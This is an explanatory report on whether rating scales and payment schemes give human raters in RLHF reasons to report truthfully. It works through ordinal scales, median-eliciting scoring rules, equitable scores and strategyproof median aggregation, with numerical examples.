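# Do rating scales give human raters a reason to tell the truth? Incentives in ordinal feedback for AI training

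## How ratings are collected and what a truthful rating is

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI model on people's judgments of its outputs. Developers use it for qualities that a program cannot easily check, such as whether an answer is helpful or a story is engaging. The people who give these judgments, called raters, usually use a short scale. They may grade one answer from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, or compare two answers and choose between "slightly better" and "much better". Most raters work for pay and under review, and their grades shape a model. Each of these can give a rater a reason to enter a grade they don't believe.

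*Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) called RLHF the primary strategy by which leading AI companies make their language models more capable and controllable. People still do some of the judging, but AI models now do part of it too, and the balance between the two for the latest models is unknown, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.8, as quoted by ConductAtlas, mentions workers on data platforms who help through "preference selection", safety evaluation and adversarial testing.

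### From the rater's screen to the trained model

A rating starts with a prompt, often from a real user. One or two models produce two responses to it, and a rater reads the prompt and both responses and records how the responses compare. In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) published one of the largest open collections of such judgments for the chip company NVIDIA. More than 6,400 raters in 77 countries and regions compared 40,476 pairs of responses. Each rater chose among six labels: −3 (the first response is much better), −2 (better), −1 (slightly better), 1 (the second response is slightly better), 2 (better) and 3 (much better). Raters could instead mark that neither response was valid. They also had to justify their choice in 10 to 50 words.

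A preference-strength label is an ordinal judgment of how much better one output is than another. The NVIDIA scale has no zero, so raters can't record a tie. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, had used the same labels for an earlier collection. They left out the tie to reduce "sitting-on-the-fence behavior" and make raters look harder at small differences.

*Granular feedback merits sophisticated aggregation* (Kagrecha, Marklund and colleagues, 2025) found scales of 3 to 19 points in published work on training AI from human feedback. Anthropic's early RLHF work used an eight-point scale with no option for a tie. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) used five points, with "about the same" in the middle. Some developers instead ask raters to grade each output separately. In *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024), raters graded every response from 0 to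 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity.

Several raters usually see the same item, so the developer needs a rule for combining their ratings. In the two NVIDIA preference collections, three to five people label each pair independently. The researchers take the mean of the three labels that lie closest together and round it to a whole number. If those three labels span more than two points, they discard the pair. For example, they would discard a pair labeled −3, −1, 2 and 3, because the closest three labels (−1, 2 and 3) span four points. A pair labeled −1, −1 and 1 is within the limit, but its mean rounds to zero, and the researchers leave such pairs out of training as too uncertain. In HelpSteer2-Preference, the limit on spread removed 10% of the tasks, and 22% of the samples had an overall label of zero. Agreement between raters, where 1 is perfect and 0 is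 the level expected by chance, rose from 0.489 to 0.878 over the whole procedure. Some of that rise is automatic, because the procedure removes labels that disagree.

The developer then trains a reward model, which learns to predict how good people will judge an output to be. Projects differ in how much detail from the original grades they keep for this training. Kagrecha and colleagues found that typical pipelines reduce the labels to two or three values first, so the reward model learns which output raters preferred but little about by how much. The HelpSteer2 team instead trained a reward model to predict the grades, as numbers between 0 and 4. Finally, the developer uses reinforcement learning to adjust the original model so that its outputs score higher with the reward model.

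How a developer uses the labels affects raters' incentives. A rater who exaggerates "slightly better" to "much better" can change the result if the developer averages the labels or trains on the strength of preference they indicate, but not if the reward model learns only which output won.

### What makes a scale ordinal

On an ordinal scale, the order of the grades has meaning, but the spacing between them may not. A 4 is better than a 3 and a 3 is better than a 2, but the two steps aren't necessarily equal. The psychologist Stevens (1946), in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, gave the hardness of minerals as the classic example. He held that any renumbering that preserves the order leaves such a scale as good as before. By that standard, a developer could number the five grades 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10 without losing information.

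The median survives this renumbering and the mean does not. Suppose three raters give output A the grades 4, 4 and 4, and give output B the grades 3, 3 and 5. A has the higher mean, 4 against 3.67. If the top grade now carries the number 10, B's mean rises to 5.33 and B wins, although no rater has changed their mind about anything. The medians stay at grade 4 for A and grade 3 for B under either numbering. (With an even number of raters the median can fall between two grades. Averaging the two would bring the spacing back in, so the developer needs a fixed rule for choosing one of them.)

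Stevens granted means "a kind of pragmatic sanction" because in many cases they lead to useful results, but he said they are inaccurate to the extent that the steps between grades are unequal. For AI ratings, nobody has shown that the steps are equal. *The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation* (2022), a paper on how researchers evaluate text-generating systems, argues that averaging assumes each rater perceives equal distances between grades, that no one can verify this, and that the average can reverse the true preference between two systems. It cites a 2019 review in which 31 of 38 papers treated their scales as evenly spaced and only one gave a reason.

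Preference-strength labels raise the same difficulty. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) audits the HelpSteer3 labels to test whether stronger labels from some raters predict that another rater, whose label was held out, will favor the same output. The audit supports the view that label strength carries information, but it does not establish that the labels are equally spaced. Developers who train on strength have mostly picked the number for each label by hand. Meta's Llama 2 team, an example given in *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), tried 3, 2, 1 and 0 for "significantly better" down to "negligibly better". In that paper, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues propose estimating the boundaries between labels from the data instead.

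### Why "report truthfully" is incomplete

Spacing also affects what an individual rater should enter. Suppose a rater has to grade an answer to a tax question and cannot settle whether its central claim is correct. If the claim is wrong, the answer is close to worthless; if it is right, the answer is excellent; and there is some chance that it is partly right. The rater's belief about the grade the answer deserves might look like this:

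| Grade | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.25 |

The single most likely grade, the mode, is 1. The median is the grade at which the running total of probability reaches one half. The total is 0.40 at grade 1 and 0.55 at grade 2, so the median is 2. The mean is

0.40 × 1 + 0.15 × 2 + 0.10 × 3 + 0.10 × 4 + 0.25 × 5 = 2.65,

and the nearest grade to that is 3. Three raters could hold exactly this belief, have no wish to mislead anyone, and enter 1, 2 and 3. The developer would record a disagreement that does not exist.

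If the top grade is numbered 10 instead of 5, the mean becomes 3.9 and the nearest grade is now 4. The median stays at grade 2 and the mode at grade 1. New information also affects the three summaries differently. If the rater finds a reassuring source and moves 0.10 of probability from grade 1 to grade 5 on the original scale, the mean rises from 2.65 to 3.05, the median from 2 to 3, and the mode from 1 to 5.

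Telling raters to be truthful does not determine which grade they should give until someone specifies which summary of their beliefs the grade should report. Statisticians face the same problem in forecasting. According to *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (2009), a single-number forecast can be made meaningful by telling the forecaster in advance either the formula that will score it or the summary wanted, such as the mean or the median. Different formulas suit different summaries, and a summary is elicitable if some formula makes it the forecaster's unique best report. In this report, a truthful rating is the grade that matches the chosen summary of what the rater believes.

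People left to choose how to summarize their uncertainty choose differently. *Comparing the Point Predictions and Subjective Probability Distributions of Professional Forecasters* (Engelberg, Manski and Williams, 2006) compared the single numbers that forecasters gave with the full probability distributions they also gave. The forecasters summarized their distributions in different ways. Their single numbers tended toward the favorable side, and those who leaned that way in one survey tended to do so again in the next. If professionals differ this much, we have little reason to expect raters to settle on the same summary without instructions. Scale descriptions may not help either. The sample 1-to-5 scale in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes what each grade means ("acceptable, but nothing special" for a 3) but gives no guidance to a rater who is torn between a 1 and a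 5.

Developers normally collect only the grade, so it is hard to know how often raters hold beliefs with two peaks. *IntelliAsk* (2026), a project on generating research questions, found in a pilot that grades for effort, evidence and grounding clustered at 1 and 5. This pattern appears across many ratings, and each rater may have been quite sure each time. But when grades cluster at both ends, a rater who is unsure has good reason to hesitate between 1 and 5, and the choice of summary matters most in that case.

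A truthful rating is harder to define when the rater has no belief to summarize. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) cite decades of survey research showing that people answer questions they have no opinion on, to be cooperative or to avoid seeming ignorant, and that they often form a preference on the spot. In two datasets of human judgments about AI, removing the raters who answered most inconsistently changed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. They accept that many comparisons, especially between a clearly good and a clearly bad answer, reflect real preferences.

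A small test in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* is consistent with this. Ten participants judged the same pairs again three days later without seeing their earlier choices, and they favored the same response in 68% of 75 comparisons. The researchers found the "slightly better" labels so inconsistent that they used only the "much better" ones to test their models. Payment schemes can reward raters for reporting a belief, and perhaps for making the effort to form one, but they cannot recover an opinion that a rater never had.

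### Pay, influence and effort

Raters who do have a belief may still depart from it, and three motives matter here: earning pay, influencing the model and saving effort.

A rater's pay depends on what the reviewer checks. In the HelpSteer2 project, the vendor's quality assurance removed the work of raters whom it deemed "untrusted" or who consistently agreed too little with others, and the researchers kept only responses on which the helpfulness grades differed by two points or less. Together, these steps excluded about half of the grades collected. A rater who expects such a review has reason to predict what colleagues will enter. The middle of the scale is safe because, on a scale from 0 to 4, a grade of 2 can never be more than two points from anyone else's. Pay therefore tends to pull grades toward the middle, at least where the reviewer checks for agreement and the rater is unsure what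 others will say.

A rater who wants to influence the model has a reason to exaggerate. Suppose labels are combined under the NVIDIA rule, two raters have entered 1, "slightly better", and a third believes the right label is 2. If the third rater enters 2, the mean is 1.33 and the recorded label is 1. If the third rater enters 3, the mean is 1.67 and the recorded label is 2, as that rater wanted. Such exaggeration pushes grades toward the ends of the scale. The spread limit restrains it somewhat, because researchers may discard a pair if one label is too far from the rest. It is unclear how many paid raters care enough about the model to exaggerate, but an expert with firm views on medicine or politics might.

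Raters who save effort don't all skew their ratings in the same direction. One hurried rater may enter the middle grade every time, and another may favor whichever response came first. Developers try to discourage or detect carelessness, for instance with the written justifications in HelpSteer3-Preference. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* dropped 151 of 972 judgments because of incomplete pairs, failed attention checks or other abnormal behavior.

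The distribution of grades alone rarely shows which motive the raters had. In HelpSteer3-Preference, the labels from one vendor, Scale AI, peak near −2 and 2, while those from another, Translated, peak near zero. Wang and colleagues suggest two explanations, and the data fit both. Scale AI may have trained its raters, openly or implicitly, to give stronger judgments, or Translated's raters may simply have had easier prompts, on which the two outputs differed less.

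There are five main views on how to get usable ratings under these conditions. The first is to score each rater against a known answer. The second is to combine ratings by their median, so that raters gain nothing by exaggerating. The third is to pay raters for agreeing with one another, and the fourth is to ask for an order instead of grades. The fifth is to treat uneven use of the scale as habit and correct for it statistically. The experts in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026) used the scale very differently, with average grades from 2.30 to 3.65 and shares of 1s and 5s from 10% to 81%. The five views differ on two empirical questions: how raters respond to the pay and review they actually face, and how much of the distortion reaches the reward model.

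## Payments that make the median the best report

The first view on how to get usable ratings, which comes from statistics and economics, is that a developer doesn't need to rely on a rater's honesty if the grades can be scored against something observed later. The developer chooses which summary of the rater's belief to collect, finds a payment that is highest, on average, when the rater reports that summary, and announces it in advance. A rater who wants the money then has a reason to report truthfully.

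Such a payment formula is called a scoring rule, and it depends on the report and on an outcome not yet known when the rater reports. According to *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, a survey by the statistician Tilmann Gneiting, Savage worked out in 1971 which formulas make the mean the best report. Osband extended the question to summaries in general in 1985, and Lambert, Pennock and Shoham coined the word "elicitable" in 2008.

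### Moving the report one grade at a time

The rater in the previous section could not settle whether the central claim of a tax answer was correct. Suppose a tax specialist will later check the answer and give it a grade Y from 1 to 5. The developer pays the rater $4, minus $1 for each grade by which the rater's report r differs from Y. An exact match earns $4, and a report four grades off earns nothing.

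Now consider raising the report from r to r + 1. If Y turns out to be r or lower, the new report is one grade further away and loses a dollar more. If Y is higher than r, the new report is one grade closer and loses a dollar less. Write F(r) for the probability, in the rater's own belief, that Y is at most r. Raising the report by one grade then changes the expected loss by

F(r) − (1 − F(r)) = 2F(r) − 1.

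The change is negative while F(r) is below one half and positive once F(r) is above it. The rater should therefore keep raising the report until F(r) reaches one half, and the grade where that happens is the median. (If F(r) is exactly one half, r and r + 1 earn the same.)

The rater's probabilities for grades 1 to 5 were 0.40, 0.15, 0.10, 0.10 and 0.25. F(1) is 0.40, so moving the report from 1 to 2 lowers the expected loss by 0.20. F(2) is 0.55, so moving it from 2 to 3 raises the expected loss by 0.10. F never falls as the grade rises, so every later step also raises the expected loss, and the best report is 2.

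A different payment rule can change the same rater's best report. If the rater wins a fixed prize only for an exact match, the best report is the most likely grade, the mode. If the loss is the square of the distance, the expected loss equals the variance of the rater's belief plus the squared distance from the report to the mean, so the best report is the grade nearest the mean.

| Report | Chance of exact match | Expected distance | Expected squared distance |
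|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 1.65 | 5.45 |
| 2 | 0.15 | 1.45 | 3.15 |
| 3 | 0.10 | 1.55 | 2.85 |
| 4 | 0.10 | 1.85 | 4.55 |
| 5 | 0.25 | 2.35 | 8.25 |

The rater's best report is 1 under the exact-match prize, 2 when pay falls with distance, and 3 when pay falls with squared distance. The instruction to "report truthfully" allowed all three answers. Each payment rule makes one of them best, so the rater doesn't need to be told which summary to report.

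If a developer asks raters for one summary but pays them by a rule that rewards another, an informed rater can score worse than an uninformed one. *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* simulates this with forecasts of a volatile asset price. One forecaster knew the process behind the price and reported its true mean every day, while another always answered 0.05. On squared error, the informed forecaster had an average loss of 5.07, against 7.61 for the constant answer. On absolute error, which rewards the median, the constant answer had a slightly lower loss, at 0.96 against 0.97. A forecaster with the same knowledge who reported the median would have had a loss of 0.86.

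### Why new numbers for the grades do not matter

The payment for the median, like the median itself, survives any renumbering of the grades that keeps their order. Gneiting credits Thomson and Saerens with identifying every formula that suits a quantile, meaning the value that the outcome stays at or below with a chosen probability α. The median is the quantile with α equal to one half. Under mild conditions on smoothness, the loss for a report x and an outcome y must have the form

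(1[x ≥ y] − α) × (g(x) − g(y)),

where 1[x ≥ y] equals 1 if the report is at least as high as the outcome and 0 otherwise, and g is any numbering that never decreases. If g always increases, the quantile is strictly the best report. For the median the formula reduces to half the distance between g(x) and g(y).

For grades, one line of arithmetic shows why g makes no difference. If the loss is the renumbered distance, raising the report from r to r + 1 changes the expected loss by

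(g(r + 1) − g(r)) × (2F(r) − 1).

The gap between the two numbers affects the amount of money at stake in the step but not its sign. If the developer numbers the top grade 10 instead of 5, the four steps in the example become −0.20, +0.10, +0.30 and +3.00, and the best report is still 2. Under squared-error pay, the same change moves the best report from 3 to 4. A developer can therefore pay for the median without knowing whether the gaps between grades are equal, but has to settle that question to pay for the mean.

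A developer who wants cautious grades might choose another value of α, such as one quarter. A report that is too high then costs the rater three times as much as one that is too low by the same distance, so the tax rater should enter 1.

### Which questions a payment can make truthful

For some summaries of a belief, no payment makes the true value the best report. *An Axiomatic Study of Scoring Rule Markets* (Frongillo and Waggoner, 2017) gives variance as the classic example. Osband found that a payment can work only if any blend of two beliefs with the same summary also has that summary, and variance fails this condition. The condition is necessary because expected pay under a blend is a weighted average of expected pay under the two beliefs, so a report that earns the most under both also earns the most under the blend.

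A question about confidence breaks this condition. Suppose a developer asks only "Are you sure of your grade?" A rater certain that the tax answer deserves a 1 should say yes, and so should a rater certain that it deserves a 5. A rater who thinks the grade is equally likely to be 1 or 5 should say no, although that belief is a blend of the other two. No payment based on one outcome can make all three answer truthfully. *Multi-Observation Elicitation* (2017) shows that payments based on two independent observations can elicit truthful answers about whether variance is "high", "medium" or "low". To get two observations here, two specialists would grade the same answer separately.

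Osband's condition is necessary but not sufficient. *Eliciting truthful answers to multiple-choice questions* (Lambert and Shoham, 2009) gives necessary and sufficient conditions for questions with a fixed list of answers. *General Truthfulness Characterizations Via Convex Analysis* (2012) states and proves the result in geometric form. A summary with finitely many values is elicitable exactly when the regions of belief for each value form a power diagram.

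A power diagram divides a space into regions, each defined by a point, called a site, and a weight. Each location belongs to the site for which the squared distance minus the weight is smallest. If all the weights are equal, each location belongs to its nearest site.

The link to payments is short. A report's expected pay is the sum of its pay under each outcome times the probability of that outcome, so it is linear in the probabilities. Over the space of beliefs it forms a flat sheet, perhaps a tilted one. Each report has its own sheet, and the rater picks whichever is highest at their belief. Now take a belief p and a site s with weight w, and expand the squared distance less the weight:

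|p|² − 2(s · p) + |s|² − w.

The first term is the same for every site, so only the linear remainder affects the comparison. Finding the site with the smallest value is therefore the same as finding the highest sheet. Any set of payments produces a power diagram, and every power diagram can be produced this way.

With three grades, a belief can be drawn as a point in a triangle whose corners stand for certainty about grades 1, 2 and 3. The median has two boundaries, F(1) = 1/2 and F(2) = 1/2. The first is a straight line that cuts off the corner for grade 1, halfway along both of its sides, and the second cuts off the corner for grade 3 in the same way. The median is 2 in the four-sided region between them, which contains the corner for grade 2. The two lines touch only at the midpoint of the side between grades 1 and 3. A rater there gives grades 1 and 3 an even chance each, and all three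 reports earn the same. A five-point scale has four boundaries, from F(1) = 1/2 to F(4) = 1/2, and a belief that moves steadily from low grades to high ones crosses them in order.

The mode divides the triangle differently, into three regions that meet in the middle. Borgwardt and Frongillo (2017), in *Power Diagram Detection with Applications to Information Elicitation*, draw this division for a forecaster who must name sun, rain or snow, with one site at each corner and equal weights. They also draw a division that is not a power diagram, so no payment can make the truthful report the best one, and they give an efficient test that a designer can use to check whether any proposed question has this problem.

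Lambert and Shoham studied questions with ordered answers in particular. In the simplest case, the outcome is yes or no, so a belief is a single probability. Kahng, Kehne and Procaccia explain in *Strategyproof Mean Estimation from Multiple-Choice Questions* that the theorem then implies a payment can bring out truthful answers if and only if each answer covers one unbroken range of probabilities. In their example, a university asks admitted students whether their chance of enrolling is high, medium or low. It pays them by refunding part of the application fee, and the amount depends on the answer and on whether the student enrolls.

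The same thing would work for a rater who reviews a piece of AI-written code before its tests run. Suppose the developer wants "low" to mean a chance of passing below one third and "high" to mean a chance above two thirds. These payments do it:

| Answer | Pay if the code passes | Pay if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Low | $3 | $3 |
| Medium | $5 | $2 |
| High | $6 | $0 |

A rater who moves from "low" to "medium" gains $2 if the code passes and loses $1 if it fails, so the move breaks even when the chance of passing is one third. Moving from "medium" to "high" gains $1 or loses $2, which breaks even at two thirds. A rater who thinks the chance is one half expects $3.50 from "medium" and $3 from "low" or "high". The payments also fix what the labels mean. Raters often have to guess where "acceptable" ends and "good" begins, but they can work out the boundaries from a published payment table if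 they are willing to do the arithmetic.

### The rater who always presses the same button

A payment that makes the median the best report can still reward raters who never read the item. Suppose most outputs in a project are good, and the specialist gives grades of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 to 5%, 10%, 20%, 35% and 30% of the outputs, respectively. A rater who always enters 4 is off by 0.85 of a grade on average and earns an average of $3.15 per item under the distance payment. The honest rater of the difficult tax answer expects only $2.55.

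Weather forecasters have long worried about the same problem, and many of them use equitable scores. A score is equitable if every constant forecast gets the same expected score when outcomes follow their usual frequencies. Taggart and Loveday (2026), in *On equitable scoring functions and optimal forecasting behaviour*, analyze these scores for the Australian Bureau of Meteorology and give a penalty table for ordered categories. Let P(k) be the share of all outcomes at category k or below. For each boundary k between the forecast and the outcome, the penalty is proportional to P(k) if the forecast is too low and to 1 − P(k) if it is too high.

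The step-by-step argument works here too. Apart from a weight that the designer chooses for each boundary, raising the report from k to k + 1 changes the expected penalty by

F(k)(1 − P(k)) − (1 − F(k))P(k) = F(k) − P(k).

A rater who hasn't looked at the item knows only the usual frequencies, so F(k) equals P(k) and every step is worth nothing. All buttons then earn the same, and the rater can earn more only by learning something about the item.

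But the best report is now the grade at which the rater's belief crosses the usual frequencies, which in general matches the median only when P(k) is one half at every boundary. The difference is large for the tax rater. In the project with mostly good outputs, F(k) exceeds P(k) at every boundary, so the best report is 1. If the outputs were mostly bad instead, with shares of 50%, 20%, 15%, 10% and 5%, F(k) would be below P(k) at every boundary, and the rater should enter 5 with the same belief. Taggart and Loveday find the same effect in rainfall forecasts. Under a widely used equitable score, a forecaster who sees a 40% chance of dry weather and a 10% chance of heavy rain should forecast "dry" in a wet climate and "heavy" in a dry one. When the belief crosses the usual frequencies more than once, the best report can also depend on the designer's weights.

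This makes equitable scores a poor fit for a developer who wants grades with a stable meaning across projects. A smaller change solves most of the problem. Taggart and Loveday note that adding an amount that depends only on the outcome doesn't change the best report. The developer can pay a fixed fee plus a bonus equal to the distance from 4 to Y minus the distance from r to Y. A rater who always enters 4 then gets no bonus, and one who always enters another grade gets a negative bonus on average. The tax rater still does best by entering 2 and expects a bonus of $0.40. But raters who always enter the same grade still get the fixed fee, and the developer needs to know which constant grade would pay best without this change.

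### Risk, effort and missing outcomes

All of this assumes that raters care only about their average pay. Risk-averse raters, who would accept lower average pay for a steadier income, can have a reason to misreport. Kiefer (2016) points out in *Incentive-Compatible Elicitation of Quantiles* that scoring rules for quantiles may not get such people to report the true quantile. Suppose the tax rater counts the first $2 of pay in full and every dollar after that at half its value. Entering 2 is then worth 2.15 to them on average and entering 3 about 2.23, so risk aversion pulls their report toward the middle of the scale. A 3 can never be more than two grades out, while a 2 earns only $1 if the specialist gives a 5.

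Kiefer's remedy, which builds on a method by Karni, is to pay raters in chances at a prize. To adapt it to grades, the developer waits for the rater's report and then randomly picks one of the four boundaries between grades, say the one just above k. If the report was k or lower, the rater wins the prize when Y is also k or lower. If the report was higher than k, a coin flip decides whether the rater wins. The rater should want to bet on Y being k or lower, rather than take the coin flip, exactly when F(k) is at least one half, and reporting the median arranges this at every boundary. Because the rater gets either the prize or nothing, risk aversion doesn't change the best report. The practical drawback is that raters have to understand and trust a lottery.

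Risk may also matter less than the example suggests. A rater who grades hundreds of items for small, independent payments faces little uncertainty about the total, so they can focus on maximizing the expected payment for each item. Risk matters more when a few scored items decide a large bonus.

Weak incentives near the best report are harder to avoid. Entering 3 instead of 2 costs the tax rater ten cents on average. Under the lottery, the chance of winning is about 61% with a 2 and 60% with a 3. Few people would work out their median for so small a gain. A defender can reply that a mistake with such a small penalty is usually between neighboring grades, happens when the rater's belief is almost evenly balanced, and does the data little harm.

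The reply doesn't cover effort. If looking up the tax question let the rater match the specialist's grade every time, expected pay would rise from $2.55 to $4. The extra $1.45 is a good return on two minutes of reading but not on an hour. A rater who skips the hour and enters 2 still reports truthfully, but the belief reported is poorly informed. Kiefer observes that the size of the reward doesn't change which report is best, but does affect how much work the expert puts in.

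Developers can make the payment steeper without raising its average by increasing both the starting amount and the deduction, but if they increase them too much, raters who make large errors will owe money. For example, if the deduction doubles to $2 per grade and the tax rater's average pay stays at $2.55, the starting amount is $5.45, and a rater who is three grades off owes the developer 55 cents.

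*General Truthfulness Characterizations Via Convex Analysis* presents a much steeper scheme, by Shah and Zhou, for questions with right and wrong answers. Workers may skip questions. Each correct answer multiplies their pay by 1/T, where T is a confidence threshold, and a single wrong answer reduces it to zero. With T at one half and three scored questions, three correct answers might earn $8, two correct answers and a skip $4, and any wrong answer nothing. Answering raises a worker's expected pay only when their confidence is above T. This is the only truthful scheme that pays nothing to someone whose every attempted answer is wrong. It is also very risky for the worker, which strengthens the incentive to answer and worsens the problem of risk aversion.

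The most serious limit is that most ratings of AI outputs have no Y. Code can be tested and a forecast can be checked against events, but nothing happens later to show that a short story deserved a 4. The usual proposal is for the developer to have specialists grade a few items and use those grades as the outcome. If raters believe the scored items are chosen at random and cannot recognize them, they have the same incentives as if every item were scored. Hidden test questions rely on the same reasoning.

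This greatly extends the method's reach, but it changes what the rater reports. The best report is the median of the rater's belief about Y, and Y is now a specialist's opinion. A rater who thinks the specialist is wrong about what makes an answer helpful earns more by predicting the specialist's grade than by giving their own. For a tax answer, that may be what the developer wants. For questions of taste or values, it defeats the purpose, because developers collect those ratings to learn what different people think. Borgwardt and Frongillo note that when not even a specialist's grade is available, raters can only be scored against each other's reports.

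Scoring rules also address only the incentives that come from pay. A rater who wants an output to do well in training can enter 3 for the tax answer instead of 2 and give up ten cents on average. Anyone who values the extra influence at more than ten cents still has a reason to exaggerate, unless the developer combines the grades so that exaggerating has no effect.

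## Taking the median of all ratings so that exaggeration does not pay

The second view on how to get usable ratings comes from social choice theory, which studies how to combine many people's judgments into one. People who hold this view set pay aside and assume that raters care about the resulting model. They also assume that each rater has a grade in mind for an output and wants the combined grade to be as close to it as possible. A rule for combining grades is strategyproof if no rater can bring the combined grade closer to the one they have in mind by misreporting it, whatever the other raters do.

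Conitzer and colleagues give an example on a scale from 0 to 10. Two raters grade a response 6, and a third thinks it deserves a 3. If all three report truthfully, the mean is 5. If the third rater reports 0 instead, the mean falls to 4, which is closer to the 3 that rater wanted. The median is 6 in both cases, so the third rater gains nothing by exaggerating.

Conitzer and colleagues accept that raters have less reason to manipulate their grades when they don't know the rule or one another's grades, but they compare relying on that ignorance to relying on obscurity for computer security. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) also treats raters as strategic once they understand the rule. It adds that ordinary reward-model training on comparisons can give raters a reason to misreport, as averaging grades can, because it can amount to a Borda count, a voting rule that gives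 an option points for each rival it beats.

### How far raters exaggerate under averaging

The other two raters in the example can respond by raising their reports from 6 to 9. The mean of 9, 9 and 0 is 6 again, and the third rater can't report below 0. This is an equilibrium, since no one can now gain by changing only their own report.

*Pure Nash Equilibria under the Affine Mechanism* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) derives such equilibria for raters who each want to minimize the squared distance between the average and their own target. If all the targets differ, at most one rater reports anything other than the scale's minimum or maximum. A rater whose report lies between those limits could still move the average either way, so the average must already equal their target, and it can't equal two different targets. On a scale from 0 to 10, for instance, raters with targets of 3, 6 and 7 report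 0, 8 and 10 in equilibrium. The mean is 6, which matches the middle rater's target, but that rater had to report 8 to get it.

This happens even when raters know only that the others' targets are equally likely to lie anywhere on the scale, a case Li and colleagues also study. With n equally weighted raters, a share of 1 − 1/n report one end of the scale or the other. For five raters on a scale from 0 to 10, everyone who believes the grade should be below 4 reports 0, and everyone who believes it should be above 6 reports 10. Between those points, raters multiply their distance from the midpoint by five, so a rater who believes in 5.5 reports 7.5. With more raters, each has less influence and exaggerates more to make up for it.

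In the two three-rater examples, strategic raters bring the mean to 6, which is also the median of their real opinions. This doesn't always happen. Raters whose real opinions are 1, 2 and 9 report 0, 0 and 10, which gives a mean of 3.33. A developer who averages strategic reports therefore can't assume that the result is the average opinion. The individual grades are also distorted, and anyone who later trains on 0, 8 and 10 can't recover the real opinions of 3, 6 and 7.

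Actual labels, such as those in HelpSteer3-Preference, don't peak at the ends of the scale like this. Most paid raters probably don't exaggerate as much as the theory predicts, which isn't surprising, since it assumes that they care only about the outcome and lose nothing by giving a false rating. Developers also have reasons to keep the mean. Li and colleagues note that it can give better estimates of what serves the group, gives people with extreme opinions a voice, and is easier to explain.

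### Why the median resists exaggeration

The proof has three cases. Suppose the number of raters is odd, and hold every report fixed except one rater's. Let t be the grade that this rater believes is right, and let m be the median when they report t.

If t equals m, the rater already has the result they want.

If t is below m, any other report up to m leaves the median at m, because the same reports still lie on either side of it. A report above m either leaves the median unchanged or moves it further from t.

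If t is above m, reports of m or higher change nothing, and reports below m can only lower the median, moving it further from t.

The argument assumes that the rater only wants the result to be as close as possible to their own grade, t. Economists call such preferences single-peaked: the rater likes the result less the further it moves from t in either direction. Renumbering the grades without changing their order doesn't affect the proof, just as it doesn't affect which grade is the median of one rater's belief.

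Strategyproofness guarantees only that a truthful report never does worse than a false one, so a false report may do equally well. The third rater in the first example loses nothing by entering 0 when the other two both enter 6. But entering 0 is risky if the rater isn't sure what the others will enter. If they enter 1 and 6, a truthful 3 would be the median, while a 0 would make the median 1.

Hervé Moulin showed in 1980 which rules have this property. As Li and colleagues state the theorem, the strategyproof rules for single-peaked preferences are exactly the generalized medians, in which the designer adds fixed "phantom" votes to the real ones and takes the median. With three raters and two phantoms, placing one phantom at each end of the scale gives the ordinary median of the real grades. Placing both at the bottom gives the lowest real grade. A developer might prefer the second rule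 for safety ratings, where one serious objection should be enough for a low grade.

With an even number of raters, averaging the two middle grades can reward exaggeration. Suppose four raters believe in 3, 4, 6 and 8, so the honest result is 5. The rater who believes in 4 can report 2, which makes 3 and 6 the middle grades and moves the result to 4.5. *Collective intelligence through aggregation* (Dietrich and List, 2026) suggests alternatives such as always taking the lower of the two middle grades or choosing between them at random. The problem is worse if raters may enter a range, such as "between 7 and 9". *Strategy-proof interval aggregation* (2026) proves that a rule for combining ranges can be efficient, be strategyproof and treat raters equally only if the number of raters is odd and the rule is a median.

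Dietrich and List also defend the median on grounds other than incentives. With an odd number of raters, it is the only grade that one majority considers not too high and another majority considers not too low. A few extreme answers barely affect it. Their example is Francis Galton's 1907 report on about 800 people who guessed the weight of an ox at a fair. The median guess was 1,207 pounds, and the true weight was 1,198.

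Some developers never combine the grades for each item and instead train a reward model on all of them together. The choice between mean and median then depends on the loss function, the formula that measures the model's errors during training. As with payments to raters, squared error favors the mean and absolute error the median. *Loss Functions, Axioms, and Peer Review* (Noothigattu, Shah and Procaccia, 2018) studies this choice for a model that learns how reviewers turn scores on separate criteria into an overall recommendation. Within a wide family of loss functions, only the sum of absolute errors meets three requirements: the model matches a unanimous recommendation, ranks one paper at least as high as another that received worse recommendations, and is strategyproof. The proof covers the case in which every reviewer sees every paper and agrees on the criteria scores. Most collections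 of AI ratings are much less tidy.

### When ratings are linked

The proof by cases covers one item at a time, but ratings for AI training often constrain one another. When they do, taking the median for each item can produce a set of results that no rater could consistently hold. Dietrich and List show this with an example of three experts who estimate a country's output per worker, its number of workers and its total output.

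| | Output per worker (thousand euros) | Workers (million) | Total output (billion euros) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 116 | 25 | 2,900 |
| Expert 2 | 87 | 39 | 3,393 |
| Expert 3 | 106 | 26 | 2,756 |
| Median | 106 | 26 | 2,900 |

Each expert's third number is the product of the first two. The medians don't follow this rule, since 106 thousand times 26 million is 2,756 billion, which is not the median third number. Averages don't follow it either. A developer who collects grades for accuracy, completeness and overall quality could have the same problem if the guidelines fix how the first two grades determine the third.

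Repairing the inconsistency can make manipulation possible again. *A Social Choice Analysis of Optimism's Retroactive Project Funding* (2025) examines a blockchain project that asks voters how to divide money among other projects. One rule takes the median share for each project and then rescales the medians to add up to 100%, which lets a vote on one project affect the others. Three voters propose splits of 57/24/19, 39/48/13 and 44/9/48 (with rounding), and the rule returns about 51/28/22. If the first voter reports 60/20/20 instead, the result becomes 52/24/24, and its total distance from the split that voter really wants falls from about 13 percentage points to 10.

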